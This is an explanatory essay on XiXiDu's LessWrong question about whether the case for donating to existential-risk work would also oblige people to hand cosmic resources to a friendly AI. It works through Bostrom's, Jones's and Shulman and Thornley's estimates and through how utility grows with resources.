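# A Friendly AI's Use of Cosmic Resources and the Case for Donating to Existential-Risk Work

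## The argument and the exchange it comes from

The usual case for donating to prevent human extinction starts from the size of the future. If humanity survives, far more people may live than have lived so far, so even a small improvement in the odds of survival is worth a great deal. Around the end of 2011, Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence, explored an implication of this case in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* He imagined that humanity builds a friendly AI, a machine far more intelligent than any person that reliably acts on human values. Everyone alive at that point could expect an enormous share of the universe's resources. Wouldn't the arguments for donating to extinction-prevention charities today, he asked, then oblige all of them to donate those shares to the AI?

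XiXiDu suggested that the AI might use the extra resources to find a way to travel back in time, leave the universe, or "hack the matrix", meaning break out of a computer simulation if our world turns out to be one. Any of these would let the AI escape the end of the universe, and it could then support many more beings than an AI that stayed and ran out of energy. He did not recommend the sacrifice and was troubled that the reasoning seemed to lead there. He also wondered whether a person who reasons this way could ever have more than one goal, since the goal with the highest stakes would outweigh all the others.

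The argument relies on five terms. A utility function assigns each outcome a number showing how strongly somebody prefers it. A person who gives 10 to a week by the sea and 4 to a week at home would rather go to the sea. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the week by the sea has an 80 percent chance of going ahead and a cancelled trip is worth 0, booking it has an expected utility of 8. A marginal effect is the difference that one additional contribution makes, given what everyone else contributes. The ten-thousandth signature on a petition that needed only five thousand has almost no marginal effect. LessWrong writers of the time used "Friendly AI" to mean a superintelligence that reliably acts on human values. If doctors asked such a system to end a disease, it would do so by curing the patients, not by killing them. An existential risk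 is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, such as an engineered plague that kills everybody or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

XiXiDu's question applies utility functions far beyond the ordinary choices they are usually used to discuss. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post about agents that care about more than one universe, gives a reason for doing so. An agent has limited information about the world it lives in, so its utility function has to assign a value to every reality the agent can conceive of. On that view, a person's preferences already cover outcomes beyond our universe, even if the person has never thought about them.

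### The dispute over donations

The question grew out of an argument about a charity, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on how to make sure that smarter-than-human AI benefits humanity. In late December, Louie Helm (2011), the Institute's Director of Development, appealed for money on LessWrong in a post titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. He listed the year's achievements, including a New York conference with more than 900 attendees, and the plans for the next year, including a document arguing that reducing existential risk is the best available form of philanthropy. He also quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who thought that humanity has only one shot at the transition to smarter machines and that nobody could overestimate the importance of the Institute's work.

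In the comments, Helm clashed with Holden Karnofsky, who had started the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. Karnofsky (2016) recalls first hearing about the Institute's ideas that same year. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions several requests from followers for its view on the value of donating to the Institute.

Helm complained that GiveWell's methods would make it miss a giving opportunity as good as the Institute. He was referring to two posts in which Karnofsky argued against taking a very large but shaky estimate of a charity's impact at face value. Karnofsky wanted to combine such an estimate with a prior expectation about how much good charities can do, which lowers the most extreme estimates. Helm saw little point in estimating carefully if the evaluator then adjusts the result until it feels right. Karnofsky replied under Helm's appeal that his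 view was much closer to "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" than to ignoring extraordinary claims, and that he had already told the Institute what evidence would change his mind. He added that disliking arguments from tiny chances of vast rewards was no reason to reject existential-risk charities as such. The disagreement continued after the fundraiser, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published a detailed critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong.

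XiXiDu took up Karnofsky's slogan but applied it to a different problem. Karnofsky wanted better evidence before he would believe a large estimate, while XiXiDu worried about what follows from estimates he already believed. He agreed with a commenter who put the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity at 20 percent or more, and he did not dispute that research on friendly AI was a better use of charitable money than environmental causes. But he resisted a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the Institute. Yudkowsky had imagined humanity's descendants living in galaxy-sized civilizations two hundred million years from now. He thought they would hardly wish that their ancestors had given up a supercluster of galaxies to save 80 percent of Earth's species instead of 20 percent. XiXiDu could not point to a mistake in this, but he didn't think the value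 of colonizing a supercluster should settle what people do about extinct species now.

XiXiDu was already uneasy in 2010, when he wrote *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post whose title uses the Institute's older initials. He asked for the data behind its supporters' probability estimates and called the whole structure of mutually supporting estimates a castle in the air. One reply explained the decision rule that the Institute's defenders had in mind. Donors should discount the utility of each cause by the probability that its claims are true, then give all their money to the cause with the highest marginal expected utility per dollar, unless they are rich enough to push a cause into diminishing returns. The rule doesn't limit how much a single cause may receive, so XiXiDu could ask where it would stop.

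### The argument in steps

XiXiDu put his point as a series of questions. Written out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. People should do whatever has the highest expected utility, and the stakes of existential risk are so vast that donating to reduce it beats other uses of their money.
2. A friendly AI could turn more resources into stakes that are vaster still, by getting past the end of the universe.
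3. The same rule that tells people to donate now will therefore tell them to hand their resources to the friendly AI.
4. There will always be some further project with higher stakes, so nobody will ever be free to enjoy life.

This is a parity argument, which tries to show that anyone who accepts one conclusion must accept another because the same reasoning supports both. Somebody who is sure the donations are right may conclude that the later sacrifice is right too, but somebody who is sure the sacrifice is wrong may start to doubt the donations instead. A commenter made this point with an old philosophers' joke, "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens." Anyone who wants to accept the donations but not the sacrifice has to find a relevant difference between them, which is what the commenters tried to do.

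XiXiDu's own position was milder than it looks from the argument. He wrote that it was sensible to concentrate on whatever has the highest expected utility now, such as solving friendly AI, and to worry about the end of the universe later. But he thought the same argument would still apply once the AI existed, and that the answer mattered for what a friendly AI ought to be like.

When a commenter took him to be telling people to stop reasoning, he answered that it would be crazy to give up Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. His complaint was that people often fill in the numbers by intuition, so an impressive calculation can still be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He proposed discounting some of the utility that such calculations imply, and discounting more when acting on a mistaken conclusion would do more damage. He thought people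 already do this in private life. For example, a man does not leave his girlfriend just because the people who disapprove of the relationship would gain more happiness in total than the couple would lose.

The right size for the discount is hard to determine. One commenter pointed out that if a method is more reliable than intuition, its flaws are a reason to look for a better method rather than go back to intuition. XiXiDu agreed that people should test their methods against evidence and try to improve them, but he wanted them to be wary in the meantime of any recommendation beyond a certain scope. The commenter then asked what a person should do if the method and intuition still disagree after all the tests, and XiXiDu admitted that he had no answer. This leaves a gap in his proposal, because without some rule for the size of the discount, a reader can't tell whether it would cancel only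 the sacrifice, both the sacrifice and the donations, or neither.

### Three claims about cosmic resources

People discussing XiXiDu's question can easily confuse three claims about money and the universe's resources, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

*Cosmic resources supply most of the value in today's case for donating.* This claim is about why extinction would be so bad. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent everything their descendants might have done with other stars and galaxies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate the size of that second loss, and Yudkowsky's remark about the supercluster draws on the same idea. Someone can believe all of this and still think that no friendly AI will ever need a donation.

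XiXiDu did not suggest that people save their money today for a future friendly AI. He advised solving friendly AI first, which is a reason not to save. Money saved would not go to existential-risk work, and it would be useless for this purpose if nobody ever built a friendly AI, an outcome the charities in question exist to make less likely.

XiXiDu's question was about the claim that people who live after the creation of a friendly AI should give up their shares. By then the donations have served their purpose and no longer compete for the same money. The AI's escape project competes with whatever people would otherwise do with their shares, such as living long and comfortable lives.

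### Outcomes and probabilities

A little notation makes it easier to compare these claims. Suppose that the future can turn out in three ways. In the first, humanity goes extinct, and the utility is 0. In the *one-universe outcome*, a friendly AI exists and uses only the resources that it can reach in our universe; call the utility of this U1. In the *many-universe outcome*, a friendly AI also gains resources beyond our universe, or escapes its end, and the utility is U2. Let p be the chance that people build a friendly AI, and let q be the chance that the AI, once it exists, reaches the many-universe outcome. Then:

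Expected utility = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (1 − q) × U1 + p × q × U2

which simplifies to

Expected utility = p × [U1 + q × (U2 − U1)]

The model is crude. For instance, it leaves out futures in which humanity survives without a friendly AI and futures worse than extinction. But it covers the outcomes that XiXiDu and his critics were comparing.

A donation today that raises p by a small amount Δp adds Δp × [U1 + q × (U2 − U1)] to expected utility. A sacrifice made after the AI exists can no longer affect p. If it raises q by Δq, it adds Δq × (U2 − U1), which people then have to weigh against what they gave up. From today's point of view, money saved now for that later sacrifice adds only p × Δq × (U2 − U1), because the AI may never exist.

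This example uses invented numbers, with p = 0.3, q = 0.1, U1 = 100 and U2 = 150. It also assumes that each contribution raises its probability by one percentage point, which is far too generous for one person but keeps the arithmetic simple. Donating today then adds 1.05, compared with 0.5 for the later sacrifice and 0.15 for the savings.

If U2 is raised to 1,000,000 and everything else stays the same, the donation adds about 1,001, the later sacrifice about 9,999, and the savings about 3,000. The sacrifice is then worth roughly ten times as much as the donation, and even the savings are worth more than the donation, so XiXiDu's advice to solve friendly AI first would no longer follow from the numbers. XiXiDu went beyond a million, writing that anything which might avert the end of the universe has "effectively infinite expected utility". Whether his argument works therefore depends heavily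 on how much larger than U1 a person takes U2 to be, and one commenter wanted to deal with all such cases by capping utility. It also depends on whether Δq could be as large as Δp, which the example assumes.

### Two replies

The commenter who replied most directly to XiXiDu disputed both of these assumptions. They wrote that the difference in utility between a friendly AI and extinction is enormous, and that one's own resources have a large marginal effect on which happens. They considered the difference between a friendly AI that stays in this universe and one that spreads into others to be smaller, and thought one person's resources would have an extremely tiny effect on whether it spreads.

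In the notation above, the commenter thinks that U1 is much larger than 0, that U2 − U1 is smaller than U1, and that Δq is far smaller than Δp. The judgement about U2 − U1 contradicts step 2 of the argument, that more resources would lead to stakes vaster than those of extinction. The judgement about Δq blocks step 3, the move from those stakes to a demand on each person, because a contribution with so little effect gains almost nothing. The commenter keeps the conclusion of step 1 but bases it on ordinary probabilities, which the commenter thinks are the ones that matter for donations today. On this account, the argument that existential risk would be worth attention even at tiny probabilities is secondary, and the case doesn't need it.

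The reply, which the commenter introduced with the words "according to my utility function", is persuasive for anyone who shares the commenter's preferences. But someone who cares about each additional life equally, however many there already are, may think that U2 is millions of times larger than U1. For that person, the reply depends entirely on Δq being small enough to offset that difference.

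Another commenter thought XiXiDu was trying to discredit the reasoning behind donating to existential-risk work, which seems like a good idea, by grouping it with something absurd so that readers would reject both. The commenter replied that the two don't belong in the same class. Devoting the whole future to an AI that spends all available resources on hacking the matrix "just seems like something with low expected utility", so the commenter wouldn't choose it. The commenter therefore accepts the rule of maximizing expected utility but denies step 3, that the rule would demand the sacrifice.

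The commenter gave no calculation, but the notation suggests a possible one. While the direct reply was about a single person's contribution, the second reply is about putting everything humanity could ever reach into a single attempt, which means giving up the good lives that make up U1 in the meantime. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves nothing worth having, and let q now be the chance that this all-out attempt succeeds. The gamble then has higher expected utility than staying in one universe only if q × U2 is greater than U1, that is, if q is greater than U1 / U2. With utilities of 100 and 150, the chance of escape would have to be better than two in three, and the commenter is plainly right to refuse. With a U2 of 1,000,000, it would only have to be better than one in ten thousand. Nobody knows the chance of leaving the universe to anything like that precision, so the second reply,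 too, is only as strong as the claim that U2 is not enormously larger than U1.

XiXiDu answered that he had not meant to call the conclusion absurd. He said he was worried that people would never get to the point of enjoying life. That worry is step 4, which neither commenter addressed directly. If the commenters are right about other universes, that project will not use up everyone's resources, but another with high stakes and better odds still might.

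## Why existential-risk work is said to deserve donations

XiXiDu's argument starts from the claim that the stakes of existential risk are vast enough to outweigh other uses of money. This claim is older than the dispute on LessWrong. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other stars, and how many of those lives it forgoes with each second of delay. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light, so energy that could support happy lives is constantly wasted.

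### Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. He imagined a future civilization building a planet-sized computer around each star and using the star's energy to run simulated human minds. He cites an estimate that such a computer could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds at a time, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second.

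Many readers will doubt that anyone could build such computers, or that a simulated mind would have experiences. Bostrom gave these readers a lower figure that assumes biological humans, with ten billion living around an average star.

| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star at one time | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
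| Lives forgone per second of delay | about 10^29 | more than 10^13 |

He also mentioned a much higher estimate, 10^46 lives per century, but did not rely on it. It assumes that a civilization could put all of the supercluster's wasted energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing. The exact number matters little to his argument, because even the lowest estimate is more than ten trillion lives per second, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

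### How much of the universe people could reach

The Virgo Supercluster is a small part of what humanity might settle. The expansion of space sets the outer limit. Because this expansion is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region that such light can still reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies astronomers can now observe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie outside it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

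That still leaves around 20 billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10^21, 200 million times the number in Bostrom's calculation.

Spaceships could not travel as far as light. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a formula in which the maximum distance a traveller can cover is proportional to its speed. A fleet moving at half the speed of light could therefore get only half as far as light, and could settle a sphere with one eighth of the volume. All of these figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord cautions that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits might not hold if cosmologists replaced it.

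### Safety before speed

Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters more than settling the stars sooner. By his numbers, settling the supercluster one second earlier adds 10^29 lives, so speeding up technology even slightly might seem to do more good than almost any charity could. But humanity might never settle the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives that extinction would lose.

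He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A simple proportion gives a figure of that size. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years and support the same number of people throughout. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 percent of the possible value, and raising the chance of success by one percentage point gains the same amount. If the stars last longer, the acceptable delay grows in proportion.

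The delay worth accepting for a safety measure grows again once we allow for the chance that humanity dies out anyway, because a delay loses no value in those futures. In the notation introduced earlier, a delay of t years out of T lowers expected value by p × U1 × t / T, and a safety measure that raises p by Δp increases it by Δp × U1. The two are equal when t = T × Δp / p. If p is 0.3 and there are a billion usable years, raising p by one percentage point makes up for a delay of about 33 million years.

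As a separate check, the expansion of the universe shrinks the region that humanity can still reach. Each year of delay takes about one light year off its radius, and so removes roughly one part in 5.5 billion of its volume. If that were the only loss from delay, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting about 55 million years.

Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, the rule "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" He thought many non-utilitarians should agree that the waste is enormous. They could value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they did not count a person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist or because it lies in the future. He allowed that both conditions could be loosened somewhat, for example for people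 who also care about diversity and think that a larger population adds less and less of it.

### Two cases for a donation

Bostrom's argument from cosmic stakes supports a donation even when the donation will almost certainly achieve nothing. His lower figure for the population of a fully settled supercluster is 10^23 biological people, so a gift that reduces the risk of extinction by one part in a quadrillion (10^-15) adds 100 million people in expectation. Whether such small chances should influence anyone is disputed, but a donor who accepts the multiplication doesn't need the risk to be high or the charity to be very effective.

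A donor can also start from the people alive today. Extinction would kill all of them, which is reason enough to work against it if the risk is sizeable. Bostrom considered what would follow if our obligations were mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and if none of today's people would live long enough to benefit from settling the stars. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He called that a large disaster, but roughly the same size as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should regard existential risk as very important while still giving weight to other problems.

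This second case gives no weight to people who might never be born, so its strength depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the available measures would reduce that likelihood.

### Jones's calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to quantify the second case. He began with the value that US agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, about $10 million. That figure is based on how much people pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks, so it isn't a price at which anybody would agree to die. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000. Output per person in the United States is around $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1 percent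 risk.

The payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it makes sense to spread it out. Assuming the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones puts the payment at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That would be right only if the money removed the whole risk, so he had to adjust the figure for how well the spending works.

To do this he modelled a person who divides income between consumption and safety. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes:

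s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thought 0.01 was a cautious guess. He set the risk at 1 percent, well below the median answers of 5 or 10 percent in a survey of AI researchers. The value of a life, $10 million, is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so even these low figures justify spending about 1.8 percent of national income.

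His full model gives a much higher answer. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also changed the assumptions one at a time:

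| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |

In Jones's model, the right amount to spend is sometimes nothing. If the risk is 0.1 percent and everything else stays at the baseline, even the first dollar is worth more to people as consumption. Some spending is worthwhile at 1 percent but none is at 0.1 percent, a difference that a donor moved by cosmic stakes would hardly notice.

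Jones did not claim to know the true values, so he ran the model 10 million times with random values from wide ranges. The average result was 8.1 percent of output. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65 percent gave at least 1 percent of output. He told Gilson (2026), who covered the work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US output would be more than $310 billion a year.

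The weakest input to Jones's model is the effectiveness of the spending. He assumed that spending a year's output would eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, and did not base this range on evidence about safety research. Someone who thinks money can do little about the dangers of AI could accept the rest of the model and still spend nothing.

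### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley looked at specific measures rather than a general spending curve. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the total risk over the next hundred years at 17 percent or more, combining 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85 percent per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

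Shulman and Thornley then listed measures the US government could take, such as developing vaccines in advance for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding research on AI safety. They expected the programme to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discounted it by 7 percent a year for ten years, which left $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone would cover the cost.

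Most of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which the paper considers more realistic, the benefits would be more than five times the cost. Neither reduction comes from a detailed calculation. The paper defends the lower one, 0.1 percentage points, by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the paper's cautious figures, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so a reader who finds one in a thousand only slightly too generous can still accept the conclusion.

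These results are about governments. A private donor bears the whole cost of a gift while its benefits are spread over everybody on Earth, so self-interest alone gives almost no reason to donate. Somebody who cares about other living people does have a reason, but has to compare the gift with other ways of helping them. By Shulman and Thornley's definition, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives worldwide in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that comes to $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the reduction is 0.5 percentage points. These are averages for the whole programme, and the best projects within it should save lives for less. Even so, a donor could reasonably prefer a charity that prevents deaths from disease. The second case makes existential-risk work a serious candidate for donations, but not necessarily the best one.

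### Which case the parity argument touches

Shulman and Thornley avoided arguing from cosmic stakes because they thought the argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for measures such as isolated underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would not put up with this, and Shulman and Thornley did not think a democratic government should impose it on them.

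XiXiDu's worry arises even without a friendly AI, because the same reasoning would already require people to give up most of what they own.

In Jones's model, the best level of spending rises quickly as more future people are counted. His baseline counts only people alive today and puts the best spending at 15.8 percent of output. When he added an equal number of future people, it rose to 29.5 percent. He stopped there, but his equation also works for larger future populations. If everything else stays the same, the best spending is about 83 percent of output for a future population a thousand times today's, and about 99 percent for one a million times today's. Bostrom's lower figure for the Virgo Supercluster is more than ten trillion times today's population.

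The second case for donating does not support the later sacrifice. Once a friendly AI exists, people who gave it their resources would be worse off, and the gift would not save them from an early death. Someone who donated to protect living people would therefore have the same reason to oppose the sacrifice, so the parity argument fails at step 3 for this donor.

Bostrom pointed out, however, that if medicine can stop ageing, some people alive today might survive to see the stars settled and then live for billions of years. The end of the universe would eventually threaten them, so they would have a personal reason to help the AI find a way to escape it. But they would be paying to extend their own lives, as people do when they buy a safer car. Unlike people bound by the endless duty XiXiDu feared, each of them could stop when the extra years were no longer worth the price.

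Many donors probably accept both cases. If the parity argument persuaded them to give up the first, they would still have whatever reason the second gives them. Shulman and Thornley thought that a government relying only on the second case would also lose little safety, because the most effective measures against extinction save enough living people to justify their cost. Each further measure adds less. In one of their examples, a pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving the chance of escape removes half a percentage point. If another measure has already halved the second chance, halving the chance of escape removes only a quarter of a point.

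### If other civilizations took the resources instead

Bostrom's calculation treats everything humanity fails to use as wasted. In a footnote, he admits that this is less certain for larger regions, because somebody else may get there first. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, describes models in which one ambitious civilization among hundreds of galaxies is enough to start a rapid expansion from galaxy to galaxy. In these models, the nearest expanding civilizations are around a billion light years away, well inside the region we could reach, so they could settle much of it if we didn't.

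A 2025 estimate found that others would recover at least 84 percent of humanity's potential resources, or 64 percent on a more conservative estimate. The higher figure comes from measuring areas on a graph from simulations of how civilizations appear and spread, which Tristan Cook published in 2022, so it is less precise than it looks.

The estimate also depends on an unusual view about decisions. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of us on other planets, who face the same choices and make them in the same way. Some decision theorists think that when we choose, we should count the effects of our copies' choices along with our own. On this view, universes with many civilizations carry more weight, because they are likely to contain more copies of us. Those universes also contain others who can use what we leave behind. If we count only the effects we cause ourselves, the recovered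 share falls to at most 50 percent on Cook's figures, and to at most 1 percent on the more conservative ones.

Even if the 84 percent is right, the loss from extinction depends on what the other civilizations would do with the resources. Let r be the share that they recover, and let v be the value they create with each unit of resources, relative to what humanity would have created. The loss from extinction is then U1 × (1 − r × v) instead of the whole of U1. With r at 84 percent, the loss is only 16 percent of U1 if aliens would use the resources as well as we would (v = 1), and 58 percent if they would create half as much value (v = 0.5). If they would create nothing that we have reason to value (v = 0), the loss is the whole of U1, as Bostrom assumed. The 2025 estimate covers r but not v, and we know of no alien civilization whose values we could use to estimate v.

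Other civilizations might also arrive late, after many of the stars had burned out. A rough correction for this in the same analysis lowers the recovered share from 84 to about 79 percent. The share would be higher if a second intelligent species evolved on Earth and settled the stars in our place. This might happen if humans died out but other complex life survived, since Earth should remain habitable for another one or two billion years.

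Bostrom's numbers remain enormous even after a large reduction. The conservative version of the estimate assumes that competition would limit humanity to 5 percent of the reachable universe, and that 36 percent of this share would go unused if we died out. Extinction would then leave 1.8 percent of the reachable universe unused, or about 3.6 × 10^19 of its 2 × 10^21 stars. This is more than three million times the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster. Donors persuaded by Bostrom's original figure therefore have little reason to change their minds.

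The estimate matters more for choosing which danger to work on. If a plague wiped out humanity, other civilizations could still settle the stars. But an AI that wiped out humanity might settle much of the region before they arrived. Research on making AI friendly would therefore keep more of its cosmic value than work on preventing plagues or nuclear wars.

For a donor who wants to protect people alive today, it doesn't matter whether aliens would settle the galaxy if humans died out. If a plague killed eight billion people, those people would lose just as much either way.

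## How much better more resources would make the outcome

The commenter who answered XiXiDu most directly in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* thought that the gain from escaping into other universes (U2 − U1) is smaller than the gain from survival (U1), so U2 is less than twice U1.

An AI that escaped would have far more matter and energy to use, so whether the commenter is right depends on how quickly utility grows with resources.

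### Linear, logarithmic and bounded utility

Let r be the amount of resources, measured in universes. An AI that fills our universe has r = 1. For the many-universe outcome, take the arbitrary value r = 1,000,000.

With *linear* utility, U(r) = r, so twice the resources are twice as good. The gain from escape is then 999,999 times the gain from survival, and the commenter is badly wrong.

With *logarithmic* utility, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, however much there was before. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives an example in which a year of life today has a utility of 2 and a year in a world ten times as rich has a utility of 2 + ln(10), or about 4.3. Another tenfold increase would add only 2.3 more.

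To apply the same rule to stars, suppose the utility of the future is ln(1 + n), where n is the number of stars people use. Our reachable universe has about 2 × 10^21 stars, so using them all gives a utility of about 49. Having a million such universes instead of one would add ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, which is 28 percent of the gain from survival. The commenter is right in this case, but logarithmic utility has no ceiling. If we could reach as many universes as there are stars in ours, the gain from reaching them would equal the gain from survival.

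With *bounded* utility, more resources are always better, but no amount can raise utility above a fixed ceiling. A simple example is U(r) = r / (r + k), which has a ceiling of 1. Here k is the amount of resources that brings utility halfway to the ceiling.

### Which moral views lead to which shape

Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, have utility that is approximately linear in resources. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* uses them as its example of people who see no upper limit to value, since enough happy people can make up any amount of it. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, that extra resources can be more or less useful at some scales. But these differences should even out over very large distances, where the universe looks much the same everywhere.

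The personal benefit people get from more resources usually levels off much sooner. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites a finding by O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues that wealthy nations are often past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being. If a few planets' worth of energy gave people everything they wanted for themselves, they would gain almost nothing for themselves from a second universe.

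This also makes giving a smaller sacrifice. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, discusses people whose utility has the form f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves, with quickly diminishing returns, and y is what they spend on moral goods, with roughly constant returns. Suppose someone gets 10 × ln(x) from spending on herself and 1 from each unit she spends on others. She keeps 10 units and gives away the rest, whether she starts with 20 units or a billion. If she had a billion and thought the AI's escape was the best cause, she might give it nearly everything and still keep as much as she wanted for herself.

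Not everyone is like this. Forethought points out that some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Others might spend their surplus on building endless temples to their god.

Extra universes may also add little for people who value variety. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, considers this objection to creating new universes in a laboratory. If copies of a person in parallel universes count as a single person, a universe full of copies adds much less value than one with the same number of new people.

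But one universe might not have room for every kind of life. On Bostrom's figure of 10^25 simulated minds per star, our reachable universe could support 2 × 10^46 minds at a time, or 2 × 10^56 lives over a trillion years if each lasted a century. If lives can differ in 200 yes-or-no ways that matter, there are about 10^60 possible kinds of life, far more than one universe could hold. With only 100 such differences, there are about 10^30 kinds, and one universe could hold all of them many times over. Someone who values variety therefore has to decide how different two lives must be for the second to add something new.

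Other people care mainly that humanity survives at all. If each settlement has an independent chance p of lasting, the chance that at least one of n settlements lasts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 50 percent, ten settlements bring this to 99.9 percent, and further settlements hardly matter. But the end of the universe would destroy every settlement in it, so humanity can last forever only by escaping. This gives people who want humanity to last forever a strong reason to want a way to escape, though it matters little to anyone who would be content with a trillion years.

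### Where utility flattens

Bounded utility doesn't guarantee that the commenter is right. The bound limits how good many universes can be, but one universe might still leave utility far below it.

With k = 0.01, one percent of our universe is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. U1 is then about 0.990 and U2 is almost exactly 1, so the gain from escape is about 1 percent of the gain from survival. With k = 100, it takes a hundred universes to get halfway. U1 is about 0.0099 and U2 about 0.9999, so the gain from escape is about 100 times the gain from survival. In general, the ratio between the two gains is k × 999,999 / (1,000,000 + k), which is close to k unless k is very large. The commenter is right only if k is below 1.

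The last column of this table shows what the shapes imply for a sacrifice. Suppose humanity has no chance of escape unless it gives up half of the universe's resources to try. If the attempt fails, people live on the other half.

| Utility function | Gain from survival | Gain from escape | Chance of success that would justify giving up half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 999,999 | 1 in 2 million |
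| Bounded, k = 100 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.5% |
| Bounded, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Logarithmic, in stars | 49 | 13.8 | 5% |
| Bounded, k = 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 50% |

People can estimate their own k by asking which gambles they would take. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with very little suffering and no war. One possible gamble gives up a guarantee of this utopia for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. By Forethought's common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to make that gamble worthwhile.

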